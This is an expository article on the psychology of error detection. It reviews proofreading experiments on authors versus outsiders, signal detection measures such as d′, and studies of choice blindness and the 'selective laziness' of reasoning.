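# Why people catch others' mistakes more readily than their own

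## What counts as catching a mistake, and how own and others' mistakes are compared

People who write, argue or program often overlook errors in their own work that someone else finds quickly. Psychologists have offered several explanations. Authors may know the text too well to read what is on the page, go easy on their own arguments, or rely on introspection that reveals little about their own biases. They may also lack the knowledge that would expose the error, in which case rereading will not help much. The same question has come up for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers now ask them to check text and code that the same models wrote. The apparent size of the gap, and whether there is one at all for a given kind of work, depends a good deal on what counts as catching an error and who is compared with whom.

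An analyst finishes a report, reads it through twice and misses "the the" in the opening line both times. The analyst then sends it to a colleague, who sees the mistake at once. Here the analyst is the *author*, the person who produced the work, and the colleague is an *outsider*, a checker who did not produce it.

When a colleague catches a doubled word that an analyst missed, this doesn't prove that the analyst is blind to their own errors, because doubled words are hard for everybody to notice. Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2018), in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, tracked people's eyes as they read sentences that other people had written, then asked whether each sentence contained an error. Readers noticed a repeated "the" on 46% of trials, and only 66% of the time even when their eyes had landed on both copies. If the analyst and the colleague each have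 an independent 46% chance of noticing, the analyst will miss the doubled word and the colleague will catch it about a quarter of the time (0.54 × 0.46), though neither has any special blindness. The colleague also never hears about the doubled words that the analyst catches before sending. The anecdote is therefore consistent with both a real gap and luck, and only counting can distinguish them.

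### Slips and mistakes of judgement

The doubled word is a *slip*, which Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined as an action that the person did not intend. He analysed roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. In one, someone puts the lid of the sugar bowl on the coffee cup. In another, someone who meant to buy fish drives straight home because the route to the fish shop is almost the same. He deliberately left out errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems. Those are *mistakes of judgement*, in which the action or sentence comes out as intended but the plan or belief behind it is wrong.

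The psychologist James Reason, whose classification of errors is among the most widely used, gives medical examples in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake of judgement, as has a junior doctor who doesn't know that the dose needs adjusting. Reason also distinguishes *lapses*, which are failures of memory, such as a nurse forgetting to give a dose on time. Lapses can be grouped with slips here, since the plan was sound in both cases.

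Authors have a better chance of catching their own slips than their own mistakes. On Norman's account, people catch a slip by comparing what they meant to do with what they did. If the intention itself is wrong, as in a mistake, this comparison reveals nothing. When the analyst rereads the line with the doubled word, she can notice the error because she never meant to write "the" twice. But if she has blamed a fall in sales on a price rise when the real cause was a late delivery, every sentence will say what she meant it to say. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005) make the same distinction in *Prospective issues for error detection*, a review of this research. People can detect slips without outside cues, whereas they discover mistakes through a bad outcome, an obstacle that stops them, or another person.

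Slips can still be hard to catch, because the person has to compare the action with the intention at the right level. One of Norman's cases is a van driver who wanted the passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window". The passenger was baffled, and the driver repeated the request several times without hearing the error. Norman's explanation is that the driver was monitoring whether the word came out properly, and "window" did. For the same reason, a proofreader who checks only spelling will miss a wrong word that is spelt correctly.

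Mistakes of judgement are also hard to study because the right answer can be disputed. In a passage reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason points out that the ideal plan is not always obvious, so people can go on debating a mistake after someone has found it. Nobody disputes a doubled "the", but a colleague who rejects the analyst's explanation of the sales figures may be the one who is wrong. An experiment on such errors therefore needs an independent way to settle who is right.

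### Noticing, locating and correcting

"Catching" an error can involve noticing that something has gone wrong, identifying what it is, and correcting it, and these don't always happen together. Blavier and colleagues distinguish the three, following earlier work by Abigail Sellen and Norman.

Norman describes someone who noticed an error without identifying it. A speaker saw their partner cutting loose threads with the scissors reserved for hair and protested, "That's a hair comb." The partner apologised and fetched another pair. When the speaker corrected the word a minute or two later, the partner reported having had a vague feeling that something was wrong without knowing what. In another case, a speaker told a story about a water skier who was nearly hit by "another car". A listener pointed out the error, but the speaker doubted it until a second listener agreed. So a person may not accept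 that they made an error even when someone else has noticed and located it.

Experiments differ in how much a reader must do to be counted as catching a mistake. Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026), in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, asked readers, "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" A reader can correctly answer yes without being able to locate the error, or can answer yes because of something other than the error the researchers inserted. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* had readers underline the errors, which requires locating them. Correcting an error requires still more, and here writers probably have an advantage because they know what they were trying to say. Someone else could therefore notice more of the errors in a text than its writer does, but correct fewer of them.

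### Detection rate and false alarms

The *detection rate* is the share of the errors present that a checker finds. To calculate it, researchers have to know how many errors there were, which usually means planting them or having experts count them. Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, analysed nearly 600 everyday slips and mistakes from a diary study. The diaries are a rich source on how people notice their own errors, but they cannot provide a detection rate because nobody records an error that nobody noticed. Norman refused to print percentages for his own collection of errors, partly because observers are selective in what they record.

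A detection rate, even an accurate one, isn't enough to judge a checker, because someone who objected to every sentence would find every error. So researchers also count *false alarms*, which are correct things that a checker reports as errors. As an invented example, suppose two people check the same report of 200 sentences, of which 20 contain an error and 180 are correct.

| | Errors found (of 20) | Detection rate | Sound sentences flagged (of 180) | False-alarm rate |
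|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 16 | 80% | 9 | 5% |
| Checker B | 16 | 80% | 54 | 30% |

Checkers A and B detect the same share of mistakes, but a sentence that A flags has a 64% chance of containing one, compared with 23% for B. An author who works through B's list will spend most of their time on sentences that were fine.

If Checker A became harsher but stayed just as good at telling sound sentences from faulty ones, A might find more of the errors, 19 out of 20, but also flag 36 sound sentences instead of 9. A would only have become more willing to flag sentences, but someone who looked only at the detection rate would conclude that A had got better at finding errors.

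Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, is the standard way to separate a checker's ability to tell faulty sentences from sound ones and their readiness to flag a sentence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains it clearly. Each sentence raises some degree of suspicion in the checker. Faulty sentences raise more on average, but the two ranges overlap because some faulty sentences look correct and some sound ones look wrong. The checker flags any sentence whose suspicion level passes a threshold, called the *criterion*. Lowering the criterion catches more errors but also flags more sound sentences. To catch more errors with fewer false alarms, the checker must discriminate better, which reduces the overlap.

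A common measure of that ability is *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the average suspicion that faulty and sound sentences arouse, in units of standard deviation. One calculates it as

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into the corresponding position on a normal curve. A value of 0 means that the checker cannot tell the two apart. Checker A has a d′ of about 2.5 and Checker B about 1.4. The harsher version of A, with a 95% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, still comes out at about 2.5. The formula assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both sorts of sentence, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the equal spread is often doubtful. Still, some such measure is needed, because even subtracting false alarms from hits leaves strictness and discrimination mixed up. (Their vocabulary can mislead: a checker who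 flags freely has a "liberal" criterion, though most people would call that checker strict.)

Before signal detection theory, radiologists were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently, and no one could say why. Part of the reason was that some were readier than others to call an image abnormal. Teachers then told radiologists to go through all the images with a low bar for suspicion and go back over the suspicious ones with a high bar.

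People still confuse being stricter with being better at telling true from false. In *Bad News*, an online game that over a million people have played, players spread misinformation themselves to learn its tricks. Early evaluations found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game, and researchers took this as a sign that it worked. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe how two of them reanalysed the available data, including ratings of true headlines. In all but two of the data sets, players had become more distrustful of news in general and no better at telling true from false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reached much the same result with new data.

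Any comparison of authors with outsiders has the same problem. If the colleague finds more errors in the analyst's report than the analyst does, the colleague may be better at spotting errors or just quicker to object. To tell which, researchers also have to count the colleague's wrong objections.

### Three ways to compare own and others' errors

Experiments on the gap mostly follow one of three plans.

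In the plan *two works, one checker*, the same person checks a piece of their own work and a piece of someone else's. This keeps the checker's knowledge and reading skill the same, but the two works contain different errors, and some errors are much easier to find than others. Bentley's *The Role of Lexical Properties in Detecting Repetition Errors* summarises earlier findings that readers overlook a repeated "the" about 50% of the time and a repeated content word about 10% of the time. Suppose an analyst's report contains doubled "the"s and her colleague's contains doubled nouns. She will catch about half of her own errors and about 90% of her colleague's. She will seem worse at checking her own work, even though ownership had no effect.

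Much smaller differences also affect how often people catch a mistake. Staub, Wolf and Dillon cite experiments in which people rejected "The editor of the magazine are reviewing the articles" between 80% and 88% of the time. With "magazines" in place of "magazine", the sentence is just as ungrammatical, but people rejected it only 60% to 72% of the time.

The usual remedy is to swap texts within a group, so that each serves once as somebody's own work and once as somebody else's, and differences in difficulty even out. One of the two data sets in which *Bad News* seemed to improve judgement shows why this matters. Its 1,002 Indian participants all saw one fixed set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the later set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues tested the same headlines on 150 other Indian participants, swapping the sets between halves of the group,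 and found no reliable change in discrimination or strictness. Their participants came from a different pool, so the swap may not be the whole explanation for the different result, but it is the most obvious one.

Even with swapping, the analyst checks her own report with the same knowledge and beliefs that produced its errors. Researchers can instead plant identical errors in both works. This works quite well for slips but less well for mistakes of judgement, because a false claim inserted by an experimenter will clash with what the analyst believes, unlike the false claims she wrote herself.

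In the *one work, two checkers* design, an author and an outsider check the same text. Both face the same errors, so a difference in how many they catch can't come from one set of errors being harder to find. This design is also the closest to working life, where a manager would want to know whether a second reader finds errors that the author misses. But the two checkers also differ in what they know about the subject, how often they have read the text, how strict they are, and perhaps how much they care.

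Blavier and colleagues review studies of industrial and other high-risk work in which detection depended on the type of error and who was looking for it. In one study, operators easily detected their own errors of execution, but it took an outsider to identify errors of diagnosis. In another, detection by a third person was fairly infrequent, at about 30%, and outsiders did better if they were experts in the field, if the error was a mistake rather than a slip, and if they were present at the time. An expert outsider may catch more errors than the person who made them because of expertise, and a novice may catch fewer for lack of it, so neither result tells us much about whether people go easy on themselves.

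Only the *one work, one checker, two labels* design holds both the content and the checker fixed, changing only who the checker believes produced the work. For instance, a person might judge an answer they gave earlier while believing that it came from a stranger. This design bears most directly on selective laziness, the claim that people scrutinise others' arguments more strictly than their own. If the verdict changes with the label, the difficulty of the errors and the checker's knowledge can't explain the change.

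The plan works only if the checker believes the label about whose work it is. People who recognise their own work have to be excluded, and those who remain may not be typical. If the same person judges an item under both labels, their memory of the first verdict interferes with the second. Assigning the labels at random to different people avoids this, but the groups being compared then match only on average. If checkers reject more bad work under one label, they may simply be stricter under that label, so the study also has to include good work under both labels.

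Relabelling also has a limit that better execution will not remove. A checker who believes her own report is a stranger's still knows the text as well as she did before, and still lacks whatever knowledge she lacked when she wrote it. Relabelling can therefore show that people go easier on work they think is theirs. Even if it finds no such leniency, authors may still miss more mistakes than outsiders do, through familiarity or ignorance, and testing this requires an outsider to check the same report.

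## Proofreading one's own writing

Most people would say they miss their own typing errors because they see what they meant to write. The psychologist Tom Stafford gives the same explanation in Reader's Digest, saying that "we know what we meant to write" and that this makes it harder to see what we actually wrote. Psychologists call this claimed difficulty in catching one's own errors the *self-generation effect in proofreading*.

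Norman held that people catch slips by checking the result against the intention. If so, authors should be the best proofreaders of their own typing, because nobody knows the intention better. The popular claim is that they know it too well, and so never look at the page closely enough to make the comparison. Researchers have been testing how familiarity affects proofreading since the 1980s, and have found both that it helps and that it hurts.

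### How familiarity could hide a typing error

Readers see print sharply only at the centre of their gaze, so they move their eyes along the line in jumps of about eight letters. Between jumps, the eyes rest for a little under a quarter of a second in what is called a *fixation*. Readers don't fixate on every word. *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019), a dissertation that includes two proofreading experiments, cites an estimate that proficient readers of English skip up to a third of the words in a passage. Readers are most likely to skip short and common words.

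Readers also look less at words they can predict. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* (Harris and Perfetti, 2016) describes two eye-tracking studies of this. In one, readers were less likely to look directly at a word if the earlier part of the sentence made it predictable. In the other, they looked at "popcorn" for slightly less time after "buttered" than after "adequate".

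Suppose an analyst types "form" where she meant "from" and rereads the paragraph immediately. She remembers roughly what comes next, so her eyes skip more words and spend less time on the others. She takes in less of the print and fills the gaps from memory, so she reads "from". Each step is plausible, but the last doesn't necessarily follow, because she might take in less of the print and still see enough to notice the error.

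Harris and Perfetti tested whether people miss more errors in predictable words. They asked 80 students to proofread a long passage about Al Gore, adapted from Wikipedia, in which 40 words each had one wrong vowel. Some students saw "sistem" after "solar", where almost anyone would expect "system", and others saw it after "cosmos". A word counted as predictable if at least five of ten online workers supplied it when it was blanked out, and as unpredictable if no more than one did. Students missed more of the misspellings in predictable words. The same thing happened in two further experiments, in which the researchers told students to read only for errors or only for comprehension.

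This supports the final step, though none of the students had written the passage. Any reader can predict "system" after "solar", whereas an author can predict her own sentences because she remembers them. Memory changes how people read only slightly. In one study that Burgoyne describes, people reading an essay for the second time made 9.3 fixations per sentence instead of 9.8, and each lasted 243 milliseconds instead of 254.

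### Familiar texts by other people

In *Proofreading familiar text* (1983), the psychologist Levy had some participants read correct versions of short passages several times and then proofread versions with errors in them. Others proofread the passages without having seen them before. According to Burgoyne, the participants who knew the passages found about 10% more of the errors and were faster, which suggests that familiarity doesn't simply make people skim.

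Levy had turned real words into strings such as "ahout", which people can spot by scanning for odd-looking letters without really reading. But Levy and Begin, who repeated the work in 1984 after removing a possible flaw in the earlier design, concluded that readers processed familiar text more efficiently while still analysing both the print and the meaning. In *Processing Changes Across Reading Encounters* (1986), Levy, Newell and colleagues found that people read a text faster each time they met it and got no worse at spotting non-words. They also tested real-word errors, such as "sale" in place of "sail", which can't be found by scanning for odd spellings. Burgoyne reports that familiarity helped with these too.

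Levy and Begin favoured the explanation that people who already understand a passage have attention to spare for its words because, unlike first-time readers, they don't have to work out what it means while checking the spelling. On this view, authors should be good at proofreading their own writing.

According to Harris and Perfetti's review, Pilotti and Chodorow (2012) later got the opposite result from Levy in *Does familiarity with text breed complacency or vigilance?*, with people finding fewer errors the more familiar the text was. Pilotti and Chodorow suspected that the materials explained the difference. Levy's participants had studied and proofread whole passages, while theirs had studied whole essays and then proofread isolated sentences. Knowing an essay may help less when its sentences appear out of context, but this is a guess made after the fact.

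Harris and Perfetti also describe earlier work by Pilotti and colleagues, in which people who had typed out a passage became more likely to notice misspellings in it, but people who had written their own essay from its information did not. Composing a text may therefore produce a different kind of familiarity from copying one. Only an experiment in which people proofread what they have composed can show whether that familiarity helps or hurts.

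### Daneman and Stainton's essays

Daneman and Stainton's 1993 experiment is the main scientific support for the popular claim that people catch others' mistakes more readily than their own. They gave students 30 minutes to write a short essay on student life, then planted 24 errors in each essay. Half were non-words and half were real words in the wrong place, such as "student like" for "student life". Ten errors fell on nouns, verbs and other words that carry content, and 14 on small grammatical words.

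About 20 minutes after writing, each student proofread either their own essay, another student's essay that they had first read three times in an error-free version, or another student's essay that they had never seen. Daneman and Stainton told all the students that the essays contained added errors, so everyone knew to look for them.

The students who previewed another person's essay before checking it did best, as Levy's work would suggest. They found 7 percentage points more of the errors than students who checked someone else's essay without previewing it, and 20 points more than students who checked their own. Judging from Burgoyne's comparisons with his own data, the three groups found roughly 90%, 83% and 70% of the errors, respectively, or about 21 to 22, 20 and 17 out of 24.

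Familiarity helped outsiders but hurt authors. This could be because people proofread text differently when they wrote it themselves, or because authors know their text so much better than someone who has read it three times that familiarity no longer helps. Daneman and Stainton tried to separate these explanations in a second experiment by making students wait two weeks between writing and proofreading, so that they would no longer remember their essays word for word. Authors then found as many errors as students checking a familiar essay by someone else. Daneman and Stainton concluded that authors had trouble because of extreme familiarity, which fades.

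This result is a good reason to leave a draft alone for a while, but the experiments were small, with 10 people in each condition in the first and 20 in the second. Daneman and Stainton didn't report how much scores varied within a group, but in Burgoyne's later sample the standard deviation was about 11 percentage points. If the 1993 students varied as much, the difference between two groups of ten would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Writers scored 13 points lower than students who had never seen the essay, so the true gap could then be anywhere from about 3 points to more than 20. The effect of the delay is also uncertain, because failing to find a gap with 20 people per condition is weak evidence that the gap has gone.

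The idea that a little familiarity helps and a lot hurts can also explain almost any outcome unless someone measures familiarity separately. If authors do worse, they were too familiar, and if they do better, they were just familiar enough.

### Experiments that found no gap or the reverse

In a 2009 study of proofreading in collaborative writing, Pilotti and Chodorow found that people had an advantage when proofreading their own passages. Each participant proofread one passage of their own and one by someone else. A computer program had changed grammatical words in both into other real words, which a spell-checker would struggle to catch. The results favoured the idea that an author's memory makes an alien word stand out, since she knows she never wrote it, over the idea that memory hides errors by making the text predictable. The results also suggested that substantially changing the typeface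 and layout, which makes one's own writing look less familiar, could weaken the advantage.

Burgoyne set out to repeat Daneman and Stainton's work with more people and an eye tracker. In his first experiment, 64 students at Michigan State University each typed an essay of about 500 words on college life in 20 minutes. While they took a reading test, the experimenter corrected their errors and a program added 20 new ones, half non-words and half real words. The students then proofread on a screen, without rereading any of the text.

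He worked with pairs of students. Both members of a pair proofread the same essay, one as its author and the other as an outsider. A week later they swapped roles, and both proofread a week-old essay by the student who had been the outsider.

The authors did slightly better in the first session, finding 88.6% of the errors to the outsiders' 83.3%, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .059). A week later the outsiders were ahead, 87.7% to 84.1%, but that difference was well within chance. Daneman and Stainton's account predicts that authors will do worse at first and catch up after a delay, but the trend in Burgoyne's data was the opposite.

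Burgoyne suggested that his students might have been familiar with their essays without being overfamiliar, because they had written quickly, under instructions not to worry about literary quality, and might not have remembered much of what they wrote. But he had taken those instructions from Daneman and Stainton. If hasty writing prevents overfamiliarity, it should have done so in their 1993 study too, unless the extra ten minutes of writing time made the difference.

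Burgoyne expected studying an essay beforehand to make students worse at proofreading their own writing and better at proofreading someone else's. He tested this in a second experiment with 100 new students. Half of them spent five minutes reading an error-free version of an essay three times and trying to memorise it before they proofread the essay. Some studied their own essay and some another student's. The averages moved in the directions he expected, but not far enough to rule out chance.

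| Comparison | People compared | Own essay | Someone else's essay | Difference for authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daneman and Stainton, after 20 minutes, other essay unseen | 20 | about 70% | about 83% | −13 points |
| Burgoyne, after about 20 minutes | 63 | 88.6% | 83.3% | +5.3 points |
| Burgoyne, after one week | 48 | 84.1% | 87.7% | −3.6 points |
| Burgoyne, new students, no study | 50 | 85.4% | 85.6% | −0.2 points |
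| Burgoyne, new students, after memorising the essay | 50 | 82.8% | 88.8% | −6.0 points |

The gap among those who had memorised an essay came close to significance (p = .051). This is the best evidence for the overfamiliarity account outside the 1993 paper, but it is weak. Burgoyne predicted that study would affect authors and outsiders differently, and the formal test of that prediction was not significant (p = .194). It is also doubtful that studying made the authors much more familiar with their essays. On a ten-item sentence-recognition test, authors who had studied averaged 9.8 and those who had not averaged 9.6. Both groups scored near the maximum, so the test couldn't have shown much of a difference, and it is unclear what the five minutes of study changed.

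Burgoyne pooled his four comparisons and found that people were worse at checking their own writing than other people's by 0.11 standard deviations, or roughly one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.58 standard deviations worse to 0.35 better, so the data are compatible with people finding anywhere from about 6 percentage points fewer of the errors in their own writing to about 4 points more. He treated the four comparisons as independent, although many of the same students took part in both sessions of the first experiment. He calculated that reliably detecting an effect as small as 0.11 would take 4,298 people.

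A gap as large as the one Daneman and Stainton reported in 1993 now looks unlikely, at least for short essays. Burgoyne calculated that his first experiment had a 98% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, the size he attributes to their study, but he found no such difference. A gap of a few points is still quite possible, and may depend on how well the writer knows the text. Many people who complain that they miss their own typos have reread and revised a document for weeks. The students had spent at most half an hour on their essays, so the experiments may have missed the conditions in which the effect is strongest.

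### What the eye movements showed

With the eye tracker, Burgoyne could check the proposed mechanism as well as the outcome. If authors rely on memory, they should make fewer and shorter fixations, jump further between them and finish sooner.

In his first experiment, the authors averaged 661 fixations and the outsiders 777. The authors' eyes also made longer jumps between fixations. They finished in 188 seconds, compared with 209 for the outsiders, though that difference could easily have been chance. The authors' fixations were, if anything, slightly longer, which didn't fit the prediction. Overall, the authors sampled less of the print, as the popular explanation requires.

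Yet these authors found slightly more errors than the outsiders did. Across the whole group, students who made more fixations and took longer tended to catch more errors, but authors seem to have needed fewer fixations and less time. This fits Levy and Begin's idea that a reader who already knows the text processes it more efficiently.

The writers were not skimming in the ordinary sense either. They made 661 fixations on an essay of about 500 words, or about 1.3 per word, while people reading unfamiliar text in a classic study cited by Burgoyne made fewer than one per word. People told to look for planted errors read with unusual care, so they may fill in fewer gaps from memory than a writer glancing over an email before sending it.

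Among the students who memorised essays, the authors made 707 fixations and the outsiders 857, and the authors finished more than half a minute sooner. In this group, the authors who looked less also found fewer errors. But authors who had studied their essay didn't differ reliably from those who hadn't in their eye movements or the errors they found, so it is hard to say that memorising changed how they read.

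Burgoyne did not analyse whether students had skipped the errors they missed or had looked straight at them without noticing. The distinction matters because the popular explanation covers both. As with the doubled "the" in Staub and colleagues' study, a reader can look directly at an error and still take the sentence as intended. If authors usually miss typos this way, slowing down to look at each word will help less than one might hope.

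### Who proofreads well

Burgoyne also gave his students tests of reasoning, memory and reading, partly to find out whether missed errors come from lazy thinking. The best predictor of the share of errors they found was a test in which people choose which of five groups of four letters breaks the pattern. In his first experiment, the correlation was .45 in the second session but only .23, and not statistically significant, in the first. Reading comprehension and working memory did not predict overall performance in either session.

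In the second experiment he used the *cognitive reflection test*, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The test's correlation with proofreading was only .01, although someone who accepts the first answer that comes to mind might be expected to accept the first reading of a sentence too. Most students solved at most one of the puzzles, so the test did not distinguish well between them. A questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking predicted proofreading no better.

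Careful proofreading seems to depend partly on the person, as students who did well in one session tended to do well a week later (a correlation of .37). None of this directly tests whether authors are blind to their own errors.

### Misspellings, wrong words and grammar

How well people proofread depends heavily on the kind of error. In both of Burgoyne's experiments, students found non-words more often than real words in the wrong place, although the difference in the first session was too small to be meaningful. In the second experiment, they found 88% of the non-words and 83% of the misplaced real words. They also did better with content words (91%) than with grammatical words (82%), perhaps partly because the grammatical words were shorter and short words are easier to skip.

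In Burgoyne's first session, authors found 89% of the wrong words that were also real words, and outsiders found 80%. Authors might be expected to do better on these errors because noticing them depends on knowing what the sentence should say. For non-words, the two groups were almost level. A week later, authors and outsiders found about the same share of the wrong words, and among the new students who had not studied an essay, outsiders were 2 points ahead. Because the study compared several kinds of error over several sessions, one significant difference is weak evidence that authors have an advantage.

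Grammatical errors are harder to find than misspellings or wrong words. In *Metacognition and proofreading*, Hargis, Yue and colleagues (2016) asked 62 people, half of them students and half with an average age of 78, to find errors in short passages on subjects such as elephants and the history of criminal law. Each passage had four types of error, with four errors of each type, and people had three minutes to find them. They found about 71% of misspellings in short words, 59% of wrong words that sound like the right one, 48% of misspellings in long words, and only 38% of errors in verb tense or subject-verb agreement. Older and younger people did about equally well.

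Other people wrote all of these passages, so the readers had no memory of writing them and no intended wording to confuse with the print. They still missed nearly half of the errors. Stafford similarly concedes in Reader's Digest that other people often make the same "filling in" errors.

The participants also overrated themselves. Hargis and colleagues asked them to predict what share of the errors they would find, and they predicted 65% on average but found 53%. Straight after the task, their average estimate was still 66%. This overconfidence could lead people to believe they are worse at catching their own mistakes even if they are not. An author who thinks she has caught most of her typos, and then hears about several more from a colleague, will naturally suppose that something stopped her from seeing them. She would probably have missed about as many in the colleague's report, but she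 is less likely to find out about those.

The experiments on authors did not test the important case of people looking for errors they had made themselves. Daneman and Stainton, Pilotti and Chodorow, and Burgoyne all had people look for errors planted by someone else or by a program. Burgoyne even removed the students' own errors first, and avoided swaps such as "their" for "there" because students often confuse them. This was reasonable, because the original errors would have varied in number and kind between essays, and he would not have known whether the students could recognise them as errors. He points out that the closest everyday equivalent is an author checking proofs after a copy editor has introduced unwanted changes.

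## Judging one's own arguments as if they were someone else's

Unlike the proofreading studies, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested people on errors that were entirely their own. Volunteers solved logic problems and explained their answers. A few minutes later, the researchers showed them one of their own explanations and attributed it to another participant. More than half of those who believed the explanation was someone else's rejected it.

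The researchers concluded that reasoning is selectively lazy, meaning that people accept weak arguments when they produce them but are strict with the same arguments when these seem to come from someone else. In this design, the same person judges the same argument both as their own and as someone else's. This depends on people failing to recognise something they wrote minutes earlier, which sounds unlikely.

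### Choice blindness

People can plausibly mistake their own arguments for someone else's because of *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has swapped their earlier answer or choice for another. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the original experiment, which Johansson and colleagues published in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they then showed the chosen photograph again and asked for the reasons. On a few of these trials they had secretly swapped the two photographs, so people were explaining why they had picked a face they had turned down.

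People often fail to notice when experimenters swap their choices or answers, and give reasons for the replacements anyway. According to the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in NHPR's *The Selective Laziness Of Human Reasoning* (2016), researchers have found this with jams, teas, moral judgements and political attitudes. In the study of moral judgements, people filled in a survey, and the experimenters used sleight of hand to reverse some of the answers. Someone who had agreed that an action is wrong if it might harm the innocent would find that the form now had them agreeing that it was permissible. More than half of the participants missed such reversals and defended the opposite of their original view with coherent and detailed arguments.

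In those experiments, people mistook a choice they had not made for their own. Trouche and colleagues also needed people to mistake their own argument for someone else's.

### One problem, seen twice

Lombrozo gives an example of the kind of problem they used. A shop sells fruit and vegetables, including apples, and none of the apples are organic. What follows for sure about the shop's fruit? The options include that all the fruits are organic, that none are, and that some are not.

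This is a *syllogism*, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises, though here one premise (that apples are fruits) is left unstated. The right answer is that some of the fruits, namely the apples, are not organic. The tempting answer, that none of the fruits are organic, might be true but doesn't follow, because the shop could also sell organic pears.

Suppose the analyst chooses "none of the fruits are organic" and explains that a shop without organic apples evidently doesn't stock organic fruit. She then answers four more problems, explaining each answer. Afterward she sees all five again, each with a reminder of her answer and another participant's answer and explanation, and she may change her mind.

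For four of the problems, the reminder is accurate. The researchers wrote the explanation attributed to the other participant. It supports the right answer if the analyst was wrong, and the most popular wrong answer if she was right.

On the remaining problem, always the fourth, the reminder is false. It tells the analyst that she answered "some of the fruits are not organic". Beneath it she reads that another participant thinks none of the fruits are organic, followed by the explanation she herself gave for that answer. If she keeps the answer she now believes is hers, she has rejected her own argument and ends up with the right answer. If she had been right the first time, the researchers would have told her she had given the most common wrong answer, and keeping it would leave her wrong.

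### What people did with their own arguments

In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States did this online for 70 cents each. When the researchers described the trick at the end, 53% said they had noticed it. The main analysis covers 108 of the others, who rejected their own argument 56% of the time. Those who had argued for a wrong answer rejected it more often (42 of 64 people, or 66%) than those who had argued for the right one (18 of 44, or 41%). The share of the 108 with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

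That rise overstates how well people judged the arguments. People who had answered wrongly were always told that the right answer was theirs, so they went from wrong to right just by keeping it. If everyone had kept the answer labelled as theirs 56% of the time without reading the argument, the share of right answers would still have risen to about 51%. Roughly half of the improvement therefore requires no judgement. The gap between 66% and 41% is better evidence, since people who ignored the arguments would have had no reason to reject the bad ones more often.

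Experiment 1 couldn't show how critical people had been when they wrote their arguments, because someone who got the right answer might have guessed it at once and made up an explanation afterwards. People might also do better on any problem the second time they see it. So in Experiment 2, the researchers had 174 new participants first give a fast, intuitive answer to each problem. The participants then saw the problems again, wrote an argument for each answer, and could change the answer. After that, the researchers ran the swap as before.

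People changed few answers after writing their arguments. On the problem that the researchers were about to swap, they changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, a difference well within chance. The paper's discussion section instead says that they rejected only 5% of the wrong answers. That figure may be the share of wrong answers that became right, leaving out those that changed to another wrong answer. The share of right answers fell from 63% to 57%. Abandoning 13% of the right answers would have lowered it by about 8 points, so only about 2 points can have been gained from the 37% who started out wrong, which is about 5% of them. On either figure, having to justify an answer did not help people find out whether it was good.

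When people were shown their own arguments as if someone else had written them, those who didn't notice rejected 58% of them. They rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right answers. The share of people with the right answer rose from 43% to 64%. Practice can't easily explain this improvement, because seeing the problems a second time, when they wrote the arguments, had not improved their answers.

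The measure d′, which can be calculated from these percentages, shows how well people tell good arguments from bad ones, separately from how strict they are. Rejecting a bad argument counts as a hit, and rejecting a good one as a false alarm.

| Situation | Gave up wrong answer or argument | Gave up right answer or argument | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying one's own quick answer, all participants (Experiment 2) | 17% | 13% | 0.2 |
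| The same, only those who later missed the swap | 20% | 24% | −0.1 |
| Judging one's own argument as a stranger's (Experiment 1) | 66% | 41% | 0.6 |
| Judging one's own argument as a stranger's (Experiment 2) | 69% | 43% | 0.7 |

People who took their own arguments for a stranger's became much stricter and got better at telling good arguments from bad, but they still weren't good at it. They rejected more than 40% of their sound arguments, and their d′ of 0.7 is far below the 1.4 of even the weaker checker in the invented example of the 200-sentence report. The gap between bad and good arguments was statistically significant in each experiment (p = .02 both times), but the two analyses together include only 194 people.

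About a third of the people who had written a bad argument accepted it again when they believed it came from a stranger. They probably couldn't see what was wrong with it, since leniency towards their own work can't explain the result.

### Who noticed the swap

The main analysis leaves out the people who noticed the swap, and people who had answered the problem correctly were more likely to notice. In Experiment 1, 64% of those who had answered correctly reported noticing, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. In Experiment 2 the figures were 61% and 30%. The people left in the analysis were therefore worse at the problems than the group as a whole. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine post that borrows the paper's title, the blogger Neuroskeptic (2015) suggests the sceptical interpretation that some participants were not paying much attention to the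 problems or to their own answers.

Inattention can't explain all of the results, because people who clicked without reading would have rejected good and bad arguments equally often. But it does limit what the experiments can tell us about careful people. Someone who thought hard about a problem is more likely to remember what she wrote, and if she does, this method can't make her see it as someone else's.

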